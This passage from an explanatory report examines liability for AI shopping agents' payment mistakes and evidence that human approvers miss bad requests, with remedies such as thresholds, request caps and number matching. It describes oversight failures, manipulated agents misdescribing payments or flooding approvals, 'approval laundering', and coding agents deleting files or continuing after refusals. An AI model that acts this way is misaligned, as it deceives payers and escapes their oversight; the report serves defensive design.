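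The argument about "person" therefore gives little help to a consumer whose agent spends 540 dollars instead of 500. It is more promising when an outsider has taken control of the agent. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, state that a consumer who is tricked into sharing account information has not "furnished" an access device. That answer concerns a deceived person, though, and a bank could object that here the consumer willingly gave the agent the card details and only the agent was deceived.

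The requirement that the consumer received no benefit is another obstacle. A payer who gets two good seats for 540 dollars has received something, even if they wanted to spend less.

A consumer who loses trust in an agent should notify the bank, because telling only the agent does not end the exclusion. If the agent has been logging in with the consumer's password, the consumer should also change the password, because the bank can't distinguish the agent's logins from the consumer's.

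### The same mistake on a credit card or a business account

The payer's rights also depend on how the agent pays. For credit cards, Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin says this arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a cardholder may still dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant usually bears that loss.

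In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight connection that meets every instruction but leaves the traveller one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The airline has a strong defence because it delivered exactly the ticket the agent ordered, so the dispute is then between the traveller and the agent's provider.

Businesses have less protection. State law on wires and commercial payment orders lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company whose agent pays a forged 5,000-dollar invoice through the agreed procedure would probably have to try to recover the money from the forger.

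The table gives the likely result for the four cases, assuming that the payer gave the agent access.

| Case | Debit card or consumer transfer | Credit card | Business wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item within the limits | Payer | Payer, unless the seller failed to deliver as agreed | Payer |
| Over the limit | Probably the payer | Probably the payer | Payer, if the bank followed the procedure |
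| Manipulated by an outsider | Unclear | Often the merchant's side, if nothing arrives | Payer, if the bank followed the procedure |
| Approved without reading | Payer | Payer, with the same right to dispute delivery | Payer |

If a payment is found to be unauthorised, the consumer typically bears at most 50 dollars of the loss on a credit card and up to 500 dollars on a debit card, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. Many issuers and the card networks promise more protection. A cautious payer would therefore connect a credit card to an agent rather than a debit card.

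Some American banks are now addressing this question in their contracts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that Wells Fargo's online terms, effective 24 November 2026, treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from logging in, and its terms from January 2027 will also treat an agent's actions as authorised by the customer who gave it access.

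These clauses may have less legal effect than they appear to. If Regulation E already excludes an agent's transfers, the clauses restate the law. If it doesn't, they conflict with a section of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act that prevents consumers from waiving their rights by contract. The clauses may still discourage customers from complaining.

### How a recorded approval moves the loss

The company that supplies an agent has its own reason to ask for approval, because a record of it can help in a dispute. Goodwin expects the outcome of a dispute about an unwanted purchase to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The firm advises providers to record what the consumer reviewed and authorised, and to ask for confirmation of higher-risk payments. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* similarly expects many disputes to depend on whose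 version the evidence supports. A signed mandate can also serve as evidence, but an approval of the exact purchase is harder to dispute.

This advice works well for a provider that sends three requests a month, but it creates a poor incentive for one that sends 200. Suppose one of the 200 is a mistake that costs the payer 40 euros, and reading a request properly takes 30 seconds. Reading them all would take the payer 100 minutes a month and save 40 euros, or 24 euros an hour. Many people would reasonably skip some of the reading. The provider still gets 200 approval records at almost no cost, and those records may relieve it of liability for the 40 euros even if the payer read none of the requests.

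A provider in this position has little reason to work out which requests are worth sending, because sending fewer saves its customers time but leaves it with less evidence. It also has little reason to make the mistake stand out, since an approval protects it equally well when the important detail is at the bottom of the screen. Competition does give it a reason to send fewer requests, because people may abandon an agent that keeps interrupting them. Goodwin accepts that asking users to review the terms of each purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive.

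Banks have a similar incentive to rely on approvals, and merchants benefit because successful authentication shifts liability away from them. The payer is the only party for whom an additional approval request is mostly a burden.

### Should an unread approval count as full consent?

The first argument for treating an inattentive approval as full consent is that other parties cannot detect the inattention. A bank that receives a valid fingerprint cannot know whether its customer was reading the request or watching television. A ticket seller who has handed over the tickets has done nothing wrong. People are generally bound by contracts they sign without reading, and payments would become much less dependable if payers could undo them by saying they had not been paying attention.

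Such a claim would also be easy to invent. Greenwood warns that legal uncertainty about agents may encourage friendly fraud, in which customers dispute purchases they actually made. The April text of the PSR gives a related reason for not refunding every fraudulent payment, which is that customers might become less vigilant. The payer also chose to use an agent, saves time by doing so, and could often have set a lower limit or switched the agent off.

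However, a tap on a screen can be weak evidence of consent. The April text says that authentication does not necessarily prove authorisation, and its preamble says courts should consider the conditions in which a customer gave consent. The preamble passage is about fraudsters who manipulate people, but the number of approval requests is also one of those conditions, and measurements from other fields show that scrutiny can fall as requests accumulate.

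The comparison with an unread contract is also imperfect. A person signs a lease once and can take it home to read first, whereas an agent's provider decides how many approval requests to send, when to send them and what they say. If the provider can shift liability by asking often enough, the payer ends up covering losses caused by the provider's software. The payer's freedom to change the settings answers this objection only if the payer can reduce the number of requests without losing protection.

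Both arguments are persuasive, but they concern different relationships. Certainty matters most to the bank or merchant, who relied on the approval and didn't control the agent. In disputes with them, the payer's approval of a clear request showing the correct amount and payee should normally count as consent, even if the payer didn't read it. The objection is strongest against the agent's provider, which caused the mistake and designed the request. The provider should not escape liability for choosing the wrong concert just because its customer missed the error on the 31st request of the day.

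Under this division, the ticket seller would keep the 460 euros and the provider would compensate the payer, though perhaps only in part if the request showed the concert's name in large letters. The provider's contract may well set different terms, and suing over 460 euros is rarely worth the trouble. The payer would also need to prove how many requests they had received and what each one displayed, and at present usually only the provider has those records.

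## How approvers perform when requests multiply

Asking for approval protects a payer only if the payer notices when a request is wrong. In experiments, people who supervise AI agents often miss bad requests, and they seem to miss more of them as requests accumulate. The largest experiment tested approval of computer commands, so its figures don't apply directly to payments. A recent study with simulated purchases and older studies with bank customers are closer to payment approval.

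### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing programs and running commands on the user's computer. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking many customers to approve each command and made an automated check the default instead. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study.

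The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The automated check, a language model that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

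The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from those counts:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. In a blog post with the same title as the company's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the check still missed 11 percent.

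Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely reason for part of the fall, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner than those who read, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how the dangerous command was timed.

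Testers who had seen few requests still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. This early figure is arguably more worrying than the later one, because most of the failures would have happened even if testers had not got worse during the session.

### How far the coding result applies to payments

The company had an interest in the result, since it was replacing human approval with its own product. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to be chance, and the published counts are consistent with one another. It is harder to tell whether the testers behaved like ordinary users.

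The participants were not risking projects of their own, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. It is also unclear whether they understood the commands well enough to recognize dangerous ones. The article describes them as professional testers, while a chart caption that Willison reproduces calls them developers. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they normally would.

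Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those under the automated check. These users had their own work at stake, but they had also chosen how to run the agent, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing different work.

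A payment request is easier to understand than most commands, because "460 dollars to a ticket seller" requires no technical knowledge. The approver's own money is also at stake. A bank's challenge may require the payer to open an app and use a fingerprint, which gives them a little more time to think. But the study's commands were clearly dangerous, while a wrong payment can look normal. If the agent has picked the wrong concert, the bank's request may still show the usual seller and a reasonable price. A payer could therefore be much better than the testers at catching a 5,000-dollar charge from an unknown company, but no better at noticing that the agent chose the wrong seats.

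### Why users approve 97 percent of requests

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent. The company thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve requests without reading them, although it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers read the requests carefully. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests, but so does a reviewer who refuses one good request at random and approves the rest, including the bad one. To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests were bad, as they did with the 1,053 testers.

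Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them. But plans are also written in ordinary language and contain more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to change a detail. The nearest equivalent for a shopping agent is a proposed basket. A payer might well object to the brand of coffee in it and then approve ten separate charges for the contents without looking.

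People who tire of requests can also stop them from coming. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A payer can similarly raise an agent's spending limit until the requests stop, but this also removes the requests they would have wanted to see.

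Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. These volunteers were describing their own habits, so they were probably less careful than they said.

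The survey also suggests that people give more attention to requests that seem risky or unusual. About 77 percent of respondents looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 percent did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle a long queue if bad requests look unusual. Someone who approves payments this way will probably check a 5,000-dollar invoice but miss an unwanted weekly charge of 25 dollars.

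*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures in user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, with some reports counted in both groups. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can do almost anything.

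These counts don't show how often approval fails, because few people publish a report about a harmful request they refused. Some of the cases have close parallels in payments. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. A payer who raises a limit for one expensive order and forgets to lower it takes a similar risk.

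### A simulated day with two unrequested purchases

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of agent payments. After exclusions, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Two of these cost money: travel insurance for 12 dollars and an airport lounge pass for 25.

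Thirty-four participants had to approve or deny every action, and they approved the seven unrequested actions 40.3 percent of the time. Another 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money. The agent then requested their approval during the day for actions in the categories they had set to "ask".

| Unrequested action | Approved, if the agent asked about everything | Approved, if the participant had chosen "ask" |
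|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Buy travel insurance for $12 | 12 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
| All seven actions | 96 of 238 | 133 of 199 |

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Calling the airport is harmless, and a traveller may decide that insurance is a good idea after all. But participants who had set rules for the agent beforehand were later asked to approve 56 unrequested actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. People may drop a firm view about a type of purchase when they see a specific one that is cheap and plausible.

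Fewer requests did not lead to more careful answers. Participants with rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. In a third group, a model approved actions that looked safe and sent participants only ten requests, seven of them for unrequested actions. They still approved 46.1 percent of the seven. They did not know that most of the requests they saw were suspect, and some may have assumed that the model had already removed the bad ones.

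These comparisons have weaknesses. Participants decided for themselves which categories to be asked about, and Yan added more people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended. No real money was at stake. Eighteen requests are also too few to produce much fatigue, and the first group spent about eight seconds on each. That makes it more striking that participants, who were still fresh and saw a clear description and a price, approved the two unrequested purchases about a third of the time.

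### Bank customers and altered account numbers

Long before AI agents could make payments, researchers were testing whether people check payment details. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) examined a method in which the bank confirms each transfer through a separate channel. According to *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), a university press release, participants played customers of a simulated online bank. The bank texted each customer the destination account and a one-time code, which the customer copied to confirm the transfer. Some messages showed a different account from the one the customer had intended, as would happen if malicious software had altered the transfer.

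*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), a later paper by three of the researchers, summarises the results. With the same approval method, 21 percent of the attacks succeeded when half the digits of the account number had changed, and 61 percent succeeded when only one digit in eight had changed. An agent that buys tickets from the right seller but for the wrong night makes an error more like the smaller change, which is harder to notice.

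Alzomai and colleagues also warned that checking every transfer would become tedious and lead to apathy. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, found that many customers did not check even when they had only two invoices to pay. The study had 100 online banking customers pay them with the type of authentication they used at their own bank. For the second invoice, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number and showed the false details on the bank's confirmation page.

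Most participants did not verify their payments. Many others compared the details with the false ones on the screen instead of with the invoice. Two payments were too few to tire anyone, but participants may have learned from years of routine approvals at their own banks that checking was unnecessary.

This kind of check is harder when an agent does the shopping. The customers had an invoice showing the right account, but a payer who uses an agent often has only the agent's description of what it found. If a fake shop has deceived the agent, the agent's description will match the bank's request, and both will be wrong. To notice the fraud, the payer would have to compare the request with something the agent did not supply, such as the shop's address from an earlier order.

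People who play customers in an experiment may also take less care than people who can lose money. Open Banking (2021) describes preliminary work on fraud warnings that added a financial incentive. Participants used a mobile banking app to decide whether to make three payments, one of which was fraudulent, and earned half the value of each legitimate payment they made. A test of agent payments could use similar rewards, but it would need hundreds of good requests for each bad one to resemble a payer's normal week.

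### Sixty requests a day

Suppose the agent of a small business sends the owner 60 payment requests a day, every day of the year, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The owner receives 21,900 requests a year, of which about 22 are wrong. The table applies three detection rates from the experiments:

| Detection rate | Wrong payments caught per year | Wrong payments let through |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, testers after 50 or more requests | 1 | 21 |
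| 17%, testers early in a session | 4 | 18 |
| 79%, bank customers when half the digits had changed | 17 | 5 |

The rates come from different tasks, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. If the owner's detection rate falls from 17 to 5 percent, about three more wrong payments go through each year. Another 18 go through even if the owner stays as alert as the testers were at the start. At 200 euros per wrong payment, fatigue costs the business roughly 500 euros a year, while the errors that even an alert owner misses cost more than 3,600.

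The owner would need about 180 hours a year to find those 22 errors by reading every request properly, at 30 seconds each, so skimming may again be reasonable.

A more suspicious owner also refuses more good requests. If the owner refuses one good request in 100, the business blocks about 219 good payments a year, or ten for every wrong payment the agent proposes.

### Volume, rarity and missing information

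Reviewers can miss bad requests because there are too many requests, because bad ones are rare, or because the requests contain too little information. These causes often occur together in everyday use, but they need different remedies.

High volume leads to habituation, meaning that people respond less to something the more often it recurs. A 2018 study by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments and found that people pay less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2010 showing that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit, and work from 2012 showing that few phone users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation. A bank's approval screen also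 looks nearly the same each time, with only the name and the amount changing. The direct remedy is to send approvers fewer requests.

Even a rested reviewer may stop looking for something that almost never appears. In the best-known demonstration, published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, people searched images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when one image in 100 did. The figures may differ for payment requests, which are read rather than searched, but a rate of one bad request in 1,000 is a tenth of the lower rate in that comparison.

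Sending fewer requests makes bad ones less rare only if the system removes a larger share of the good requests than of the bad ones. If the business owner's agent bought half as much, the owner would see 30 requests a day, and still only one in 1,000 would be wrong. If software instead approved 90 percent of the good requests automatically and passed on all the bad ones, the owner would see about six requests a day, and one in 100 would be wrong. To raise the share to roughly one in ten, the software would have to approve 99 percent of the good requests and still pass every bad one to the owner.

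Even an alert reviewer who expects trouble can approve a bad request if it leaves out important information. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them bad. Every volunteer therefore faced the same low volume and high share of bad requests. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent copies the raw invoice data into the file it asks to send. The request looks harmless if it is short and names only the file and the auditor.

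Twenty participants used each version of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
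| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of arranging them around the consequence is less certain, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The study was also small, and its participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Still, they approved less than half as many bad requests with the best screen as with the worst, even though the number of requests and the rarity of bad ones stayed the same.

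A payment request can have the same gap as the file request. "230 dollars to the ticket seller" looks fine unless the payer knows that the agent paid the same seller 230 dollars a minute earlier to stay below an approval threshold.

At 60 requests a day, the most informative screen would increase the business owner's daily approval time from 16 minutes to 33, based on the median time per request. If the owner also refused good requests as often as the participants did, eight or nine good payments a day would fail. More informative requests are therefore practical mainly when there are few of them.

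It is unclear which cause mattered most among the 1,053 testers. The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits habituation. The starting rate may have been low because dangerous commands were rare, with only one per session, because testers didn't understand the commands, or because they had nothing to lose. In the smaller studies, a much larger share of requests were bad and participants approved fewer of the bad ones, which fits an effect of rarity, but those studies also used different people and tasks. A better experiment would separately vary the number of requests, the share of bad ones and the information on the screen, preferably with participants' own money at stake.

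### Requests sent to wear the payer down

An attacker can deliberately flood someone with approval requests. Somebody who has stolen a password but not the owner's phone tries to log in again and again, and each attempt sends an approval request to the phone. Eventually the owner may tap "approve" by mistake or to make the requests stop. Security specialists call this MFA fatigue (from multi-factor authentication) or push bombing. In September 2022, Uber described a break-in in which a contractor received repeated login requests and finally accepted one.

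The attack works because the attacker needs only one approval. If the owner has a 2 percent chance of approving any single request, and each answer is independent, the chance of approving at least one of 30 requests is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. In practice the answers are not independent, because the tenth request in five minutes may make one owner suspect an attack and wear another down into approving.

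A payment request usually gives the payer more to go on than a login request, because it names a payee and an amount. But when an agent does the shopping, a request that arrives while the payer isn't buying anything is no longer a useful warning sign, since the agent may send genuine ones at three in the morning. An attacker's request for 40 dollars could easily pass as another of the agent's purchases. An attacker who has manipulated the agent doesn't need a stolen password, because the agent can send the requests itself and describe each one as a retry after a technical fault.

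Number matching, in which the owner types a number shown on the login screen, makes accidental approval less likely. It offers less protection if a manipulated agent controls the checkout page and passes the number to its owner. Limiting the number of requests works in either case. If the system blocks further requests after the third, the chance of at least one approval in the example falls from 45 percent to about 6 percent.

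## Ways to ask less often and more clearly

Payment systems can reduce approval fatigue by asking about fewer payments and making each request easier to judge. The evidence for most of these remedies comes from coding agents, login systems or simulations, so their effect on agent payments is partly guesswork. A cap on total spending limits losses even when a person approves requests without reading them, so every other remedy needs to be combined with a cap.

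### Asking only about risky payments

A step-up threshold lets ordinary payments through and sends the rest to the payer for approval. Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a sensible order for the checks in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. The software first blocks anything the owner has forbidden, then allows anything the owner has marked low-risk, and refers everything else to a person. They sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone can undo it.

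The amount is the easiest test for whether to ask for approval, because the wallet and the bank both have it. A new payee also justifies a request, because a thief usually has to send the money somewhere the payer has never sent it before. Reversibility is harder to check, because the bank has only the price. A 200-euro coat that the shop will take back is a smaller risk than a 100-euro train ticket that nobody will refund. The shop has to supply the return terms, since an agent could get them wrong.

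Stripe lets a business require approval for an action, or block it, based on the amount, whether a person or an agent made the request, and the number of requests within a period. The business can also require approval for changes to the approval rules, so that an agent can't raise its own threshold without approval.

Thresholds mainly reduce the number of requests. If they let through mostly good payments, bad ones also make up a larger share of the remaining requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the effect with 125 computer actions, many deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, each request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent.

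| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the system asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking about everything is less safe than asking selectively. But the result follows from the assumption that reviewers catch every bad request at first and then tire. If they miss most bad requests from the start and get only slightly worse, as the 1,053 testers seemed to, extra requests do much less harm. Extra requests still take up time and encourage people to turn the checks off. Zhong and colleagues say some users allow every action because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session.

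The right threshold also depends on the payer. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Two members of a household could easily disagree as much about what an agent may buy without asking.

Broad categories make poor approval thresholds. In Yan's simulated day, three of the four categories mixed requested and unrequested actions. Allowing all spending would have let the agent buy the lounge pass, while banning it could have blocked a purchase the user needed. Asking about the whole category didn't solve the problem either, because participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions put to them.

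Software could also learn the threshold from past approvals, for example by no longer asking about a shop after ten approvals in a row. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than a preference. Software using this rule would stop asking about a shop even if the payer had approved all ten payments without reading the requests.

### Approving a basket or a plan

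An agent can group several purchases into one request. This reduces the number of requests and can also help the approver spot possible mistakes, such as two orders for the same coffee that would look harmless separately.

The payer should be able to change a purchase as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a version of this in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. The user simply confirms simple actions, but for others the agent hands back control so that the user can change the details or add information first. A shopper could then remove the insurance from a travel booking and keep the flight.

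The best evidence for larger requests is that Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual commands, although that doesn't show they catch more of the bad ones. But in a long basket, a payer who checks the 143-euro total and the first few lines may miss a 12-euro subscription on line 27. The screen could list new, recurring and non-returnable items first, since those are most worth reading.

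A basket is safer to approve than a plan because its contents are fixed. "Groceries for 143 euros from this shop" describes a specific purchase, whereas "a weekend in Lisbon for up to 600 euros" lets the agent choose the hotel and flights. The plan is a mandate, and the payment system should enforce it as one. Even a fixed basket needs protection after approval. Hossain and colleagues cite Wang (2026) on "approval laundering", in which the software carries out a different action from the one the user approved. If the agent adds an item after approval, the system should ask the user again.

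Batching also makes the payer wait. A weekly basket is fine for washing powder but useless for tickets that sell out on Tuesday.

### Limiting the queue

A payment system can cap the number of requests open at once, merge duplicates, and pause the agent after repeated refusals. These measures help when a fault or an attack causes too many requests, which a threshold may not catch because each request looks reasonable.

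Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones, with a reviewer who tires after 25 requests. When the system asked for approval of 88 percent of the routine actions, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time with 50 routine actions. When it asked for approval of only 26 percent, the attack failed until there were around 100 routine actions, but its success rate then rose to about 80 percent at 250. Asking selectively therefore delays the attack, but stopping it requires a hard cap on requests.

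Duplicate requests often come from retries after a time-out. The system can recognise them by their idempotency key or, less reliably, by the same payee, amount and item. When it merges requests, it must not hide a real second purchase. If a parent needs two bus passes at 15 euros each, the merged request should read "two passes, 30 euros", so the parent can tell whether the agent meant to buy both.

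A series of refused payments may mean that an agent has misunderstood its task or that somebody has manipulated it. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), a notice from Western Australia's government security centre, repeats similar American advice to investigate refused login requests, because somebody else may have the user's password. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the refusals. After a payer refuses two requests for the same purpose, a payment system could block further requests for a day and offer the payer a button to revoke the agent's access.

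The cap on open requests can cause harm. If only three requests may be open, an attacker or a faulty agent can fill all three places with nonsense and block a request to pay for a hotel room before six o'clock. Replacing the oldest request with the newest doesn't help, since the nonsense could then push out the hotel request. Reserving a place for payments with a deadline that the seller has confirmed would be better.

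### Taking the details from the payment itself

An agent may describe a payment inaccurately, so the wallet or bank should show the payer the amount, payee and recurrence from the data it will use to make the payment. It can show the agent's explanation below these details, labelled as the agent's. This gives the payer details the agent may have left out and protects them from a manipulated agent. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit people's trust in automated systems.

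European dynamic linking already covers the amount and payee of a remote payment that the payer authenticates. The approval request needs to show just as prominently whether the payment recurs. "12 euros to a film service" and "12 euros now, then 12 euros every month" both charge 12 euros today, but the second adds up to 144 euros in the first year. The bank can also work out useful facts that the agent did not supply, such as whether the payer has paid this company before.

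An agent's explanation can still help the reviewer decide what to check. Stripe lets software attach a reason to an approval request, such as a support request from a named customer. The reviewer can then look up that customer's complaint before approving a refund. The agent could give the same reason for a customer who never complained, so the reviewer shouldn't approve the refund on the explanation alone.

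Many current requests give people little to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial agent systems show a raw command on a single line. More informative formats, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, appear in other kinds of approval. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests also show whether the user can undo the action. For a payment, the request could show "refundable until Friday" or "no refunds", based on the seller's terms.

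In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller screens reduced approval of bad requests. This remains the best measurement of this remedy for agents. Norwegian banking provides some weak evidence too. *Norske bankers bekjempelse av svindel*, a report by the financial industry association Finans Norge, notes that fraud losses fell in the first half of 2025 for the first time, and suggests that wider use of the BankID app, which tells customers more clearly what they are about to do, may have contributed. Telephone companies had also started blocking scam calls in November 2024, and banks had improved their monitoring, so how much the app contributed is unknown.

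Payment data can be accurate even when the purchase is a bad one. The company name on a card payment may belong to a marketplace rather than the seller, and a fake shop's name will be displayed correctly. The data also doesn't show that a ticket is for a seat behind a pillar.

### Numbers to type and codes to scan

Some systems, such as number matching for logins, make it harder to approve a request without looking at it. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports Microsoft's finding that about 1 percent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 stolen passwords could expect to get into about ten accounts by sending a single request to each.

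Microsoft combined number matching with showing users the login's location and the application involved. Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, writes that the two measures "eliminated" fatigue attacks in studies with live customers, but gives no figures for users or attacks. According to Maddison, in *Microsoft thinks it has a new way to make 2FA security better*, the change took effect on 8 May 2023 for users of the company's authenticator app whose employers had included them. In *Implementing Number Matching*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends the method only as an interim step for organisations that can't yet adopt stronger, phishing-resistant logins.

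The Nordic countries introduced a similar check for a different fraud. A criminal starts a login or payment in the victim's name, telephones the victim pretending to be the bank, and persuades them to approve it on their phone. BankID's *Secure start will be mandatory from 1 May 2024* (2022) set a deadline for every Swedish service that uses this electronic identity to adopt the check. A customer who starts on a computer has to scan a moving QR code from its screen, and a victim on the telephone can't easily scan a code on the criminal's computer. A service used on the phone opens the BankID app directly.

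Denmark's MitID added a QR code in June 2023. Finans Danmark, the banks' association, counted cases of online banking fraud before and after the change. Rolfe's *Denmark* gives the figures for 2022 and early 2023, CPH Post's *Online banking fraud doubles in one year* (2024) gives the 2023 total, and Vixio's *Fraud Decreases In Denmark, But Criminals Still Stole $11.7M in 2024* (2025) gives the 2024 figure.

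| Period | Cases | Average per half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,897 | 1,949 |
| January–June 2023 | 5,212 | 5,212 |
| July–December 2023 | 3,915 | 3,915 |
| 2024 | 6,919 | 3,460 |

Cases fell by a quarter in the half-year after the change, as one would expect if the code worked, but were still twice the 2022 level. Other measures soon followed. *Fire initiativer dæmmer op for svindlen* (2024), a fact sheet from the Danish business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet), describes an agreement in autumn 2023 to limit instant transfers to 50,000 kroner a day. Previously, a single transfer could be as large as 500,000 kroner. By the second half of 2024, banks were also stopping nearly two-thirds of attempted scams. The code probably contributed to the early fall, but its effect on the 2024 figures can't be separated from that of the other measures.

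The Swedish data are less encouraging for the code. Polismyndigheten's *Lägesbild december 2024* (2025), a report by the Swedish police, gives the criminals' monthly proceeds from telephone fraud. Added up on either side of the BankID deadline, they come to:

| Period | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | 220 million kronor | 159 million | −28% |
| May–December | 488 million kronor | 268 million | −45% |

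The fall was larger after the deadline, but it was already well under way before it. Some services had probably switched early, which would blur the effect. However, proceeds fell by 40 percent in 2024 while reported cases rose by 6 percent, although some of the extra reports followed television coverage. If the code had been the main cause, the number of successful frauds should have fallen too. The police thought closer monitoring by banks and limits on the size of payments in Swish, a popular payment app, were the likely explanation. Proceeds fell again in 2025, to 320 million kronor, but Polismyndigheten's *Brottsvinsterna för bedrägeribrottsligheten 2025* (2026) concludes that nobody can determine which measures were responsible.

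Some criminals adapted by tricking Danes into sharing the QR code that copies the MitID app to a new phone, so MitID now checks that the two devices are close together.

These checks prove that the person approving is also looking at the screen where the login or payment began. When an agent shops on a remote server, the payer can't see that screen, so the agent would have to pass the number or code along. MitID also left online card payments unchanged because they already had other technical protections. For an agent's purchase, having the payer type the amount would make more sense. A payer who expects to spend 46 euros would probably notice when typing 460. They could still buy tickets for the wrong night, and by the fiftieth payment they might copy the figure without thinking, so typing is best kept for rare, expensive purchases.

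### A second model as reviewer

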